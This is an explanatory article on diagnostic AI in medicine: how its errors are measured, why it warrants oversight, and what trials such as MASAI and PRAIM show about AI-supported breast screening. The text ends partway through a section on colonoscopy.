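# Monitoring AI in healthcare: diagnostic errors, oversight and the common good

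## What is diagnostic AI, and how are its errors counted?

Diagnostic AI is software that uses machine learning to detect, predict or name a patient's condition. In machine learning, a program derives decision rules from past cases, such as a large set of chest X-rays and radiologists' verdicts on them, instead of having people write the rules. The resulting model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns new data about a patient into an output. Medicine used simple functions like this long before clinicians thought of them as AI. Matheny, Goldsack and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence In Health And Health Care*, include among them the ten-year cardiovascular risk calculator and the Ottawa Ankle Rules for suspected fractures, which a doctor could work out by hand. Nobody can do that with a large modern model, so clinicians have to judge it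 mostly by its record of right and wrong answers, and their judgment depends heavily on how that record is kept.

### Three kinds of tool

An image reader analyses a scan, photograph or microscope slide and produces a score, a finding or a mark on the image. A radiologist or other specialist usually looks at the same image and makes the decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls such products assistive in its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*. Its scale runs from these to autonomous products, such as software that identifies normal X-rays and writes the reports without a radiologist. Most authorised AI devices are for radiology. The FDA's radiology panel reviewed 1,094 of the 1,430 that the agency had authorised by the end of 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

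A risk predictor runs automatically inside the electronic health record, the database in which a hospital keeps its patients' test results, vital signs and prescriptions. A recurring example in the research is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, an American company that also sells the record software. Sepsis is an uncontrolled reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and a delay of hours in treatment can matter. Version 2 of the model, released in 2022, computes a score from 0 to 100 for each adult patient every 15 minutes, from inputs such as age, laboratory values, vital signs and nurses' assessments. If the score reaches the alert threshold, which each health system sets for itself, a warning prompts a clinician to consider treatment. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports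 that Epic counted 731 hospitals using version 2 in August 2025.

A large language model learns from huge quantities of text to produce text of its own. Its input is open-ended, so a doctor can type in a case history or a patient can describe a pain. The output is free text, and a patient may act on it without consulting a clinician. These features make errors harder to count. An answer can list five possible diagnoses and give sound reasons for three of them. Identical queries can also produce different answers, as Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*.

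The kinds of diagnostic AI overlap. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two products, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, that analyse a chest X-ray and draft a report for a radiologist to check. Both received an FDA "breakthrough" designation in 2026, which eases review but does not permit sale.

### Locked, updated and unregulated tools

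A locked model gives the same output for the same input because its parameters stay fixed until the maker issues an update. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA noted that the AI products it had allowed onto the market were typically locked, while other algorithms could keep learning in use and later give a different answer to the same data. In December 2024, the agency issued final guidance on an option between the two, the predetermined change control plan. Under such a plan, the maker sets out certain changes in advance and can then make them after the device is on sale, the trade news site MedTech Dive reported.

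Two hospitals with the same locked product can be running different models. Epic lets a health system retrain version 2 on its own records, and the resulting parameters differ from those at other hospitals. Language-model products can change in more ways. The maker can swap the underlying model, rewrite the prompts (the standing instructions sent with each query) or change how the software looks up documents. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists all three as ways for such a device to evolve.

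Not every tool that influences a diagnosis is legally a medical device. The classification depends partly on whether a clinician can independently check the output. Generative products are mostly unregulated so far, though reports conflict. MedTech Dive wrote in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. That is hard to reconcile with an announcement three months earlier by the company UpDoc (2026) that the FDA had cleared its software, whose language models deal directly with patients, with first deployments at four health systems. UpDoc's software manages treatment, such as insulin doses, and does not diagnose.

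### From a wrong output to a diagnostic error

*Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (National Academies, 2015) gives the usual definition of a diagnostic error: a failure to explain the patient's health problem accurately and in time, or to communicate that explanation to the patient. It covers missed, wrong and late diagnoses, and correct diagnoses that nobody tells the patient about. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, treats this definition as authoritative.

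A tool's own mistakes are different from diagnostic errors. A false negative occurs when the tool fails to flag a patient who has the disease, and a false positive occurs when it flags a patient who doesn't. A false negative doesn't become a diagnostic error if the doctor spots the illness anyway, and a correct alert can still end in a diagnostic error if nobody reads it. The software's accuracy figures alone are therefore limited evidence of what happens to patients.

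ADNEX is a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) analyses its results for 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. With a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer (true positives) and 164 did not (false positives). Of the 316 women below the threshold, 20 had cancer (false negatives) and 296 did not (true negatives).

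Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags, 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it leaves unflagged, 296 of 460, or 64%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, 414 of 578, or 72%. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated separately for patients with and without the disease, but nobody knows which group a patient belongs to when the alert fires. At that moment, a clinician can use PPV to judge how likely the flagged patient is to be ill.

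A threshold below 10% would catch more cancers but also send more women with harmless tumours to major surgery. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the choice of threshold is a medical one and must depend on the harm of each kind of mistake. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each one that a woman with cancer needed. Clinicians from several countries put the reasonable range between 5% (nineteen needless operations for each needed one) and 40% (three for every two). Two hospitals can therefore use the same model at quite different sensitivities without either making a mistake.

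Two other measures describe how good the scores themselves are, before anyone applies a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a tool scores a random ill patient above a random well one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91. But AUROC depends only on the ranking, so if every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the AUROC would stay at 0.91 even though every woman with cancer would fall below the threshold. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur, would reveal the error. In the FDA's example, if a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of breast cancer, about 20 of them should have it. ADNEX was somewhat miscalibrated, with 23% more cancers among the women than its probabilities predicted. The Epic score is not a probability. Dutta, McMurry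 and colleagues (2026) warn in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

### Why most alerts from a good tool can be false

Nearly half the women in the ADNEX data had cancer. Most tools work where disease is much rarer, and that changes the PPV drastically.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients (1%) have a disease, and that a tool for detecting it has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The tool finds 90 of the 100 ill patients and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 9,900 people without the disease, which makes 990. Clinicians therefore get 1,080 alerts, of which 90 are right, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is about 8%. The PPV is low even though the tool has not malfunctioned, because people without the disease outnumber those with it by 99 to 1, and wrongly flagging 10% of them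 produces 11 times as many false alerts as correct ones.

In general, with prevalence as the share of patients who have the disease:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Here is the same tool, again with 10,000 patients, as the prevalence changes:

| Prevalence | Ill patients found | Well patients flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 of 10 | 999 | 0.9% |
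| 1% | 90 of 100 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 10% | 900 of 1,000 | 900 | 50% |
| 30% | 2,700 of 3,000 | 700 | 79% |

Overall accuracy, the share of all patients whom the tool classifies correctly, does not show this. It is 90% in every row, and at 1% prevalence a program that flagged no one would be 99% accurate.

The table simplifies by holding sensitivity and specificity constant, but both can change when the patients change. Wong and colleagues evaluated the Epic model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, which required a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of the encounters in the analysis involved sepsis, specificity was 83%, and the PPV was 13%. MetroHealth in Cleveland had much less sepsis, 1.8%, which would normally lower the PPV, but its PPV was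 20% because specificity there was 96%. By the formula above, that specificity at Michigan's sepsis rate would have given a PPV of nearly 40%. The highest PPV of the four was 26%, or about three false alarms for each true one.

A model's measured accuracy also depends on whether one counts patients or individual predictions, since a model that produces a new score every 15 minutes can be right or wrong many times about one patient. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 hospital stays in two ways. First, they took one score per stay, using the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never had sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. AUROC was 0.86 and PPV 14.5%, about six false alerts for each true one. Second, they checked at each hour of the stay whether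 sepsis followed within eight hours. AUROC fell to 0.62 and PPV to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The second method is closer to what a nurse on the ward experiences. Wong and colleagues found a smaller gap in four health systems that had all tuned the model to their own records, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 per encounter and 0.75 to 0.86 per prediction with a four-hour window.

### Late, disputed and missing ground truth

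All of these counts depend on knowing which patients were ill. Ground truth is the best available judgment of what a patient had. Surgery can more or less establish it for an ovarian tumour, but many other conditions can't be confirmed as firmly.

Sometimes it takes a long time to establish whether a diagnosis was correct. *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* notes that a firm answer in cancer can require extensive follow-up, molecular tests and knowledge of how the patient eventually fared. Developers often settle for expert opinion instead, such as a majority vote among several pathologists who examine the same images. A hospital that wants to know this month how many cancers its AI image reader missed last month may have to wait.

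Experts sometimes disagree about how to define a disease. Dutta and colleagues ran the Epic model in silent mode at a Massachusetts hospital group, which means it ran on live patients but clinicians didn't see the output. They then scored the same 198,494 encounters against three accepted definitions of sepsis. The PPVs are for thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV |
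|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | research | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | public health surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% |

Every row uses the same patients and software but a different definition of sepsis, so a seller could truthfully quote an AUROC of 0.94 and a critic 0.85. The definition with the highest AUROC does not have the highest PPV. Definitions also change over time. Sepsis-3 dates from 2016, and Fosset and colleagues report that models trained on the older criteria perform erratically when tested against it.

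Labels on medical images can also be unreliable. In endometriosis, where tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body, clinicians differ in how they interpret scans, surgical findings and tissue samples. *The problem with the 'truth'* warns that a model trained on wrong labels will learn to reproduce the mistakes. In *Zones of (un)certainty*, a field study of medical data labelling, a researcher sat with an annotator marking calcium deposits on heart scans. A deposit could seem to lie in an organ on one scan but not on another because the patient had moved, and a shift of 3 millimetres changed how it looked. The annotator still has to draw a boundary, and the model is trained to treat that boundary as correct.

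A correct diagnosis can also be missing from the data without any sign that it is missing. Under the Sepsis-3 criteria that Wong and colleagues applied, a patient counts as having sepsis only if clinicians took a body fluid culture and gave antibiotics. If nobody suspected an infection, the patient counts as not having sepsis, even if they had it, and an alert from the tool counts as a false positive. *TRIAGE*, a paper on evaluating clinical AI, explains that when doctors have historically underdiagnosed a group of patients, a model that reproduces their bias looks accurate, while a model that detects the missed disease looks faulty.

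Finally, a working alert changes the outcome that people later use to judge it. Fosset and colleagues give the example of a sepsis warning that leads to early treatment, after which the patient does well. If a developer retrains the model on those records, it may underestimate the risk to similar patients. Silent mode avoids this problem until the hospital switches the alerts on.

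## Why is medicine a priority for AI oversight?

The case for monitoring diagnostic AI more closely than most other software rests on five claims: diagnostic errors can do permanent harm, patients can't check the AI's output, hospitals learn of errors late or never, one faulty model can repeat a mistake in hundreds of hospitals, and adoption is fast. The evidence for these claims varies in quality, and a reader can accept some without accepting all of them.

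### How much harm do diagnostic errors do without AI?

Doctors made diagnostic errors long before AI, and the harm from those errors is the baseline for judging any tool. In 2015, the National Academies reviewed the older evidence and conservatively estimated that 5% of American adults who seek outpatient care experience a diagnostic error each year. They also cited decades of autopsy research suggesting that such errors contribute to about 10% of patient deaths. Their committee thought the research too thin to support a national total.

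In *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) estimate that 795,000 Americans a year die (371,000) or suffer permanent disability (424,000) after a missed or delayed diagnosis. For each of 15 dangerous diseases, they multiplied the number of new cases by the share that doctors miss at first, and then by the share of misses that end in death or permanent disability. For stroke, 952,000 cases and a miss rate of 17.5% give 166,000 missed strokes, of which about 56%, or 94,000, lead to serious harm. After adding other vascular events, infections and cancers, they reached 603,000 cases of serious harm. In clinical studies, these three groups account for 75.8% of serious harm from misdiagnosis, so they divided 603,000 by 0.758 to estimate the total for all diseases.

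The weakest part of the calculation is the share of misses that cause serious harm. Most studies of individual diseases didn't report it, so the team took one average from five studies, in which 374 of 1,216 errors (30.8%) ended in death or permanent disability, and adjusted it for each disease using malpractice claims. Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023), in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, examine those five studies. Two surveys asked doctors to recall an error, and doctors probably recall the worst ones. Two studies reviewed records chosen for signs of trouble, which also pushes the rate up. The fifth used voluntary incident reports, which probably push it down. Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues also doubt that missing a patient's secondary illness does as much harm as missing the main one. Counting only main diagnoses lowers the total to 549,000, which they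 consider closer to the truth. They prefer to say that errors contributed to these harms, since some of the patients might have died anyway.

*Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* treats an earlier emergency department visit as a sign that doctors may have missed the diagnosis. Of patients with such a visit, 15.7% died within 30 days, compared with 14.9% of those without one. For bleeding around the brain, mortality was lower after a potential error (25% compared with 36%), probably because people well enough to go home had milder bleeds. The comparison leaves out disability and deaths after 30 days, and an earlier visit is a crude marker of error. Still, a gap of 0.8 percentage points suggests that many patients who die after a missed diagnosis would have died even with a correct one.

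Some of the inputs are also disputed. In December 2022, AHRQ published a review of emergency department errors by a team at Johns Hopkins University, and ten emergency medicine organisations objected to it in a joint letter. According to ACEP Now's *Report on ED Diagnostic Errors Sparks Controversy* (2023), the review's figure for fatal errors came from one small study with a single death, and the statistical uncertainty ran from 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths a year. Newman-Toker and colleagues took miss rates for stroke, sepsis and three other diseases from this review, although they did not base their 2023 total on its figure for fatal errors. They also used the review in a cross-check that they present as independent support.

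Later estimates are higher. Newman-Toker (2025), in *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?*, uses more recent data on visits to estimate the annual total at about 909,000. He also discusses a study at a Boston hospital in which reviewers judged that 1.1% of general medical inpatients suffered severe harm from a diagnostic error. Applied to all US admissions, that rate would mean 376,000 people a year, 2.8 times his team's earlier figure for inpatients, although he concedes that one hospital's general medical patients may not be typical.

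The true number could be well below 795,000 or somewhat above it, but even the critics' figure of half a million is very large. Nearly all these estimates leave out false positives, which can also do permanent harm, for example when they lead to needless surgery for a harmless tumour.

The first claim therefore holds for some diagnoses but not all. Newman-Toker and colleagues put the risk of serious harm from misdiagnosis at less than 0.1% per medical visit, but about 4% for a patient who has one of the dangerous diseases. Fifteen diseases account for half of this harm. This is a reason to monitor AI tools for stroke or sepsis much more closely than those for minor complaints.

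### Does oversight cost lives?

The best argument against oversight rests on these same figures. If doctors miss 166,000 strokes a year, each month that a better tool spends in review harms patients it would have helped. If a tool could prevent a tenth of the serious harm from missed strokes, it would spare about 9,400 people a year on the 2023 estimate, and a six-month delay would leave about 4,700 people dead or disabled. A regulator has some incentive to be too slow, because patients harmed by a newly approved tool can be identified and may sue, while nobody could identify the people harmed by the delay.

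The calculation holds only if the tool is better for patients, and nobody has checked this for most devices. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025 through its 510(k) route, which requires a maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The researchers could link only 34 of them to a registered prospective trial. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. A device without such a trial may still work well. But if a tool makes doctors worse, delaying it saves lives by the same calculation, and nobody can tell which is the case without outcome data. It is also not enough for a tool to catch more strokes by flagging more people. Newman-Toker and colleagues argue that trading missed diagnoses for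 false alarms should not count as improving diagnosis.

The objection is strongest against requirements that a maker must meet before selling a tool. It is much weaker against monitoring after release, since patients get the tool while the hospital collects the data. Monitoring takes money and staff time, and a small hospital might give up a useful tool because it can't spare them. But without monitoring, the hospital can't find out whether the tool is preventing the deaths the objection is about.

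Measurement has probably saved lives in human diagnosis too. Doctors now miss only 1–2% of heart attacks, which Newman-Toker attributes to new tests, standard chest-pain protocols, and quality measures tied to regulation and payment. Nobody can say how much the measures alone contributed.

### Errors that nobody notices

When an AI image reader misses a tumour, the patient sees no alert and has no reason to complain. Patients can't check a radiologist's reading either, but AI adds a step that they may not know about and can't question. Language models raise a further problem because people can consult them with no clinician involved. ECRI, an American nonprofit that tests medical devices and analyses safety reports, warns in *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma* that AI systems can give wrong answers that look authoritative.

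Doctors often don't learn about diagnostic errors either. A patient sent home with the wrong diagnosis may recover anyway, go to another hospital or die at home, and the first doctor may never hear about it. The National Academies found in 2015 that very few healthcare organisations had any process for identifying diagnostic errors, and that the number of autopsies, once an important check on diagnoses, had fallen steeply.

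The number of diagnostic errors a hospital finds depends on how thoroughly it looks for them. Newman-Toker cites two studies at the same pair of hospitals. One followed emergency patients and telephoned them later, and the other reviewed selected past records. The first found 18 times the rate of harmful diagnostic events and 27 times the rate of deaths from misdiagnosis as the second. A hospital that checks its AI only against its own records could therefore miss most of the failures. Feedback isn't always slow, since surgery can show whether a tumour was malignant soon after the prediction.

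### One model in hundreds of hospitals

An AI model that misreads a certain kind of scan can harm patients in every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor who makes the same mistake harms only her own patients. Epic's sepsis model, for example, is used in hundreds of hospitals.

Sharing a model does not by itself raise the number of errors, but a second opinion from the same model on the same scan adds no information. Suppose that 500 hospitals see 10,000 patients a year with some disease, and that doctors and the model both miss 10% of them. Either way, about 1,000 patients go undiagnosed. If two doctors err independently, they both miss the same patient only 1% of the time (10% × 10%). If a patient takes the same scan to two hospitals that run an identical model, both copies miss the disease 10% of the time because they give the same answer.

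The difference is larger when something goes wrong. Suppose a faulty update doubles the model's miss rate to 20%. Another 1,000 patients a year then go undiagnosed, but the average hospital sees only four misses instead of two. About one hospital in eight would see four or more in a normal year by chance, so no single hospital has much reason to suspect a problem. Pooled data would show misses rising from 1,000 to 2,000. A shared flaw is also easier to fix once someone finds it, because the maker can correct one model faster than medical schools can retrain thousands of doctors.

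This example exaggerates the contrast. Hospitals that use the same product often set their own thresholds or retrain it, so their errors only partly overlap. Doctors' errors are also not independent, because doctors share textbooks and habits. According to Newman-Toker, emergency departments misdiagnose stroke about 14 times as often in patients with dizziness as in those with muscle weakness, and women and ethnic minorities face a 20–30% higher risk of misdiagnosis than white men. Human mistakes also repeat across hundreds of hospitals, though a new one can't arrive overnight through a software update.

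Hospitals that buy AI tools from different companies may not be getting independent tools. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* describes research on algorithmic monoculture, in which developers build on the same datasets and underlying models, so one system after another may fail the same people. The Stanford researchers examined several skin-image models together and found racial disparities that did not appear in human dermatologists' predictions. elmerdata's *Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that Elliot Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 language models in 2025. On one benchmark, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. If the questions had four options each, random wrong answers would match about 33% of the time. The result is for general language models and doesn't give a rate for medical products, but it is a reason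 not to treat agreement between two AI tools as confirmation.

### How fast is adoption?

The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI-enabled devices, according to an ECRI (2026) announcement of 3 December. It authorised the first in 1995 and only ten in the first ten years, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, compared with 253 in 2024. The total was 1,430 at the end of 2025, so growth in 2026 has been quick but not obviously faster than before.

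The number of AI devices on the FDA's list is a poor measure of use. An authorised device may have few buyers, while software outside the legal definition of a device can run in hundreds of hospitals without being counted. The FDA also says the list is not exhaustive. Surveys of doctors are a better measure. Fierce Healthcare's *AI-fueled misdiagnoses, rural care barriers are 2026's top patient safety threats* cites an American Medical Association survey in which the share of physicians who used AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. Physicians may use AI for tasks other than diagnosis, so these figures are stronger evidence of fast adoption in medicine as a whole than in diagnosis.

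ECRI used that survey when it ranked "navigating the AI diagnostic dilemma" first among its patient safety concerns for 2026. According to Advisory Board's *ECRI names the top 10 patient safety concerns* (2026), experts from ECRI and its affiliate, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, judged each proposed topic on how severely it would harm patients, how likely it was, how many people it would affect, how hard it was to recognise or address, and how much pressure it would put on an organisation. The ranking is therefore a judgment about where harm may occur, not a count of injuries. The top concern a year earlier was clinicians who dismiss patients' symptoms.

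### What medicine already has, and how AI differs from a drug or a scanner

Medicine has decades of practice in looking for harm. Regulators collect reports of suspected side effects after a drug goes on sale. The duty to report adverse events applies to all medical devices, including those with AI (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). American hospitals have legal protection when they share error reports with patient safety organisations. Audit works for some diagnoses. For example, Britain's National Health Service has measured how long it takes to diagnose cancer and used the results to shorten that time.

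These systems are weaker in practice than in design. ECRI's 2026 list ranks the failure to recognise and report harm fifth and a culture of blame, which discourages staff from reporting, eighth. The National Academies found that companies selling health software often restrict what customers can share about its safety risks. A national system for tracking AI devices in use is only now beginning, with the FDA contract that ECRI announced in December 2026.

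AI also fits these systems badly. A tablet has the same chemical content in every hospital, and a patient who develops a rash after taking it can name the likely cause. A diagnostic tool's accuracy can vary with a hospital's patients, equipment and alert threshold, and its worst failures are often omissions, which leave no event to report. Technicians can check a scanner by scanning a test object with known properties, but no single test object can represent the variety of patients a model will be used on. The Congressional Research Service says the FDA's device rules are written for products that stay largely unchanged in use, while makers expect to keep changing AI.

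AI can also alter the skills of the people who use it. AHRQ compares doctors who work with AI to pilots in the 1970s and 1980s, who went from flying the aircraft to supervising it as autopilot spread. At first this led to new kinds of error, including missed warnings, too much trust in the machine and a loss of manual skill. To detect a similar loss of skill in medicine, a hospital would have to track how well its doctors diagnose without the software, because reports of device malfunctions don't measure this.

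## Do AI tools for scans and risk prediction help patients?

Diagnostic AI can improve a patient's health only if its output is right, a clinician does something because of it that they would not have done anyway, and the new decision leaves the patient better off. A correct alert does not help if the doctor had already spotted the problem, ignores the alert or has no useful treatment to offer. A changed decision can also do harm, for example when it leads to a biopsy for a healthy woman.

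Accuracy is the easiest thing to study, because researchers can run a model on stored scans without involving a patient. Clinical trials go further, but many measure only a surrogate outcome, such as the number of tumours found, which researchers can collect quickly and expect to reflect patients' health. Patient outcomes are the results people seek care for, such as survival, avoiding serious illness or being able to live normally. Some surrogates are well supported by evidence. For example, doctors treat high blood pressure because trials showed that lowering it prevents strokes. With AI tools, the connection between surrogate and patient outcomes is often assumed, so it matters which of them each trial measured.

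### The MASAI trial of breast screening

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, and two radiologists normally read each one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results of the MASAI trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either this way or with AI support.

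In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the image. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. This reduced radiologists' reading by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. Either the radiologists missed the tumour or it grew quickly, and these cancers tend to be more aggressive than others. Their number is therefore a better guide to how well screening works than the number of cancers it finds. The figures for cancers found at screening come from an earlier analysis of the trial, quoted in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

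| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to rule out that using AI increased interval cancers by more than 20%, or roughly one more for every 2,800 women. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The data are therefore compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, which is just within the 20% limit.

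Lund University's announcement leads with a reduction in missed cancers, which it gives as 12%. The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the other group had 93, a difference of 11 among nearly 106,000 women. If AI support had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 41% of the time. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction. The difference in aggressive subtypes of interval cancer could also be due to chance. The AI group had 43 of these and the other group had 59, but a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in seven if AI support had no effect.

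MASAI shows that, for most women, one radiologist with this software can replace two without a large rise in missed cancers or any increase in false alarms. This is a substantial benefit where radiologists are scarce, but it goes to the screening service first and reaches patients only if radiologists use the time they save well.

The rise in sensitivity has stronger statistical support (p = 0.031), but most of it comes from finding more cancers at screening, and only a small part from missing fewer that later caused symptoms. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the AI group had found its 6.4 cancers per 1,000 but had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%.

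Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, lists the trial's other limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). The trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine. The radiologists had moderate to high experience, and the researchers had no data on ethnicity. The results are also a poor guide to countries such as the US, where a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reader to replace.

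Makers also update their software faster than researchers can finish trials. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, which *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares with the newer version 2.1. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. An update like this probably helps, since more women with cancer would have two radiologists read their scans, but the trial's results are for the older version.

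The evidence for a second product, Google's breast screening system, is mostly about accuracy. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested it on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system detected 54% of the cancers diagnosed within 39 months, compared with 44% for the first radiologist, but its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%). Both sensitivities are far below MASAI's, partly because a longer follow-up counts tumours that were barely visible, or absent, on the day of the scan. The team then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care and found that its alert threshold needed resetting.

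### The German PRAIM study

PRAIM covers more varied conditions than MASAI but has a weaker design, because women were not randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM's analysis of 461,818 women at 12 German sites, with 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use an AI-supported viewer from the company Vara, and a woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists had used it.

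The software tagged the least suspicious scans, 57% of the total, as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If the radiologist judged one of these scans clear, a warning appeared with the location of the suspect area. In the AI group, the software rated 3,959 scans as highly suspicious. Radiologists had already picked up many of them, so the warning appeared for only 2,233. They accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses. They dismissed the other 1,156 warnings, and only later follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer. Radiologists also found 20 cancers on scans that the software had tagged as normal.

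Radiologists could choose which scans to read with the AI, and their choices biased the comparison. They could see the "normal" tags in their worklist, and some read those scans in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the harder ones. This left a higher share of cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their original analysis plan and reweight the data so that the two groups matched on which radiologists read the scans and how the AI had tagged them.

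The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and the recall rates were 44.5 and 38.4. After reweighting, detection was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without, and recalls were 37.4 and 38.3. The reweighting more than doubled the relative gain in detection and reversed the difference in recalls. It is sensible, and the team found almost no effect (0.8%) when they applied the same method to a comparison where the AI should have had none. Still, PRAIM's main result depends more on a statistical model than MASAI's does, and some of PRAIM's authors work for Vara.

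### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

Finding more cancers helps patients only if the additional cancers would have done harm. Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have troubled the patient. It can lead to unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy, and nobody can tell which patients were overdiagnosed because their tumours look like any others. Accuracy figures don't show overdiagnosis either, because a harmless cancer counts as a true positive and raises the tool's sensitivity.

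The worry is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that are still confined to the milk ducts and may or may not become invasive. The adjusted PRAIM results, per 1,000 women, are:

| Finding | With AI | Without AI | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All breast cancers | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (+5.7 to +30.8) |
| DCIS | 1.4 | 0.8 | +67.6% (+29.6 to +116.8) |
| Invasive cancers | 5.2 | 4.8 | +7.8% (−4.3 to +21.3) |
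| Invasive, grade 3 (fastest-growing) | 0.6 | 0.8 | −28.7% (−48.4 to −1.4) |

More than half of the increase was DCIS, and the rise in invasive cancers could be due to chance. The fall in grade 3 cancers could also be due to chance, since the researchers compared many subgroups, but it is the opposite of what one would want. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge the concern but reply that some of the DCIS would otherwise have turned up later as invasive disease. They expect two to three years of follow-up to help settle the question.

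MASAI is more reassuring on DCIS. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those in situ, and most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. It is too early to conclude from this, as the European panel does, that the extra detection is a real benefit and not overdiagnosis. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of tumours at the start. Yet counting both interval cancers and those found at screening, doctors had diagnosed about 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the control group, a difference of some 60 women. The extra cancers were either found early or overdiagnosed, and a small tumour that has not spread fits both explanations. If they were found early, the control group should catch up over the next screening rounds.

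Neither study measured deaths from breast cancer.

### Colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for cancer and adenomas, which are benign growths that can become cancerous. The doctor usually removes any adenomas during the procedure. Computer-aided detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth. This use of diagnostic AI has had more randomised trials than any other.

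*AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 44 trials by Soleymanjahi and colleagues. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients with the software, compared with 36.7% without it. In some of the trials, each patient had two colonoscopies in a row, the second to find what the first had missed. The share of adenomas missed in these trials fell from 35.3% to 16.1% with the software.

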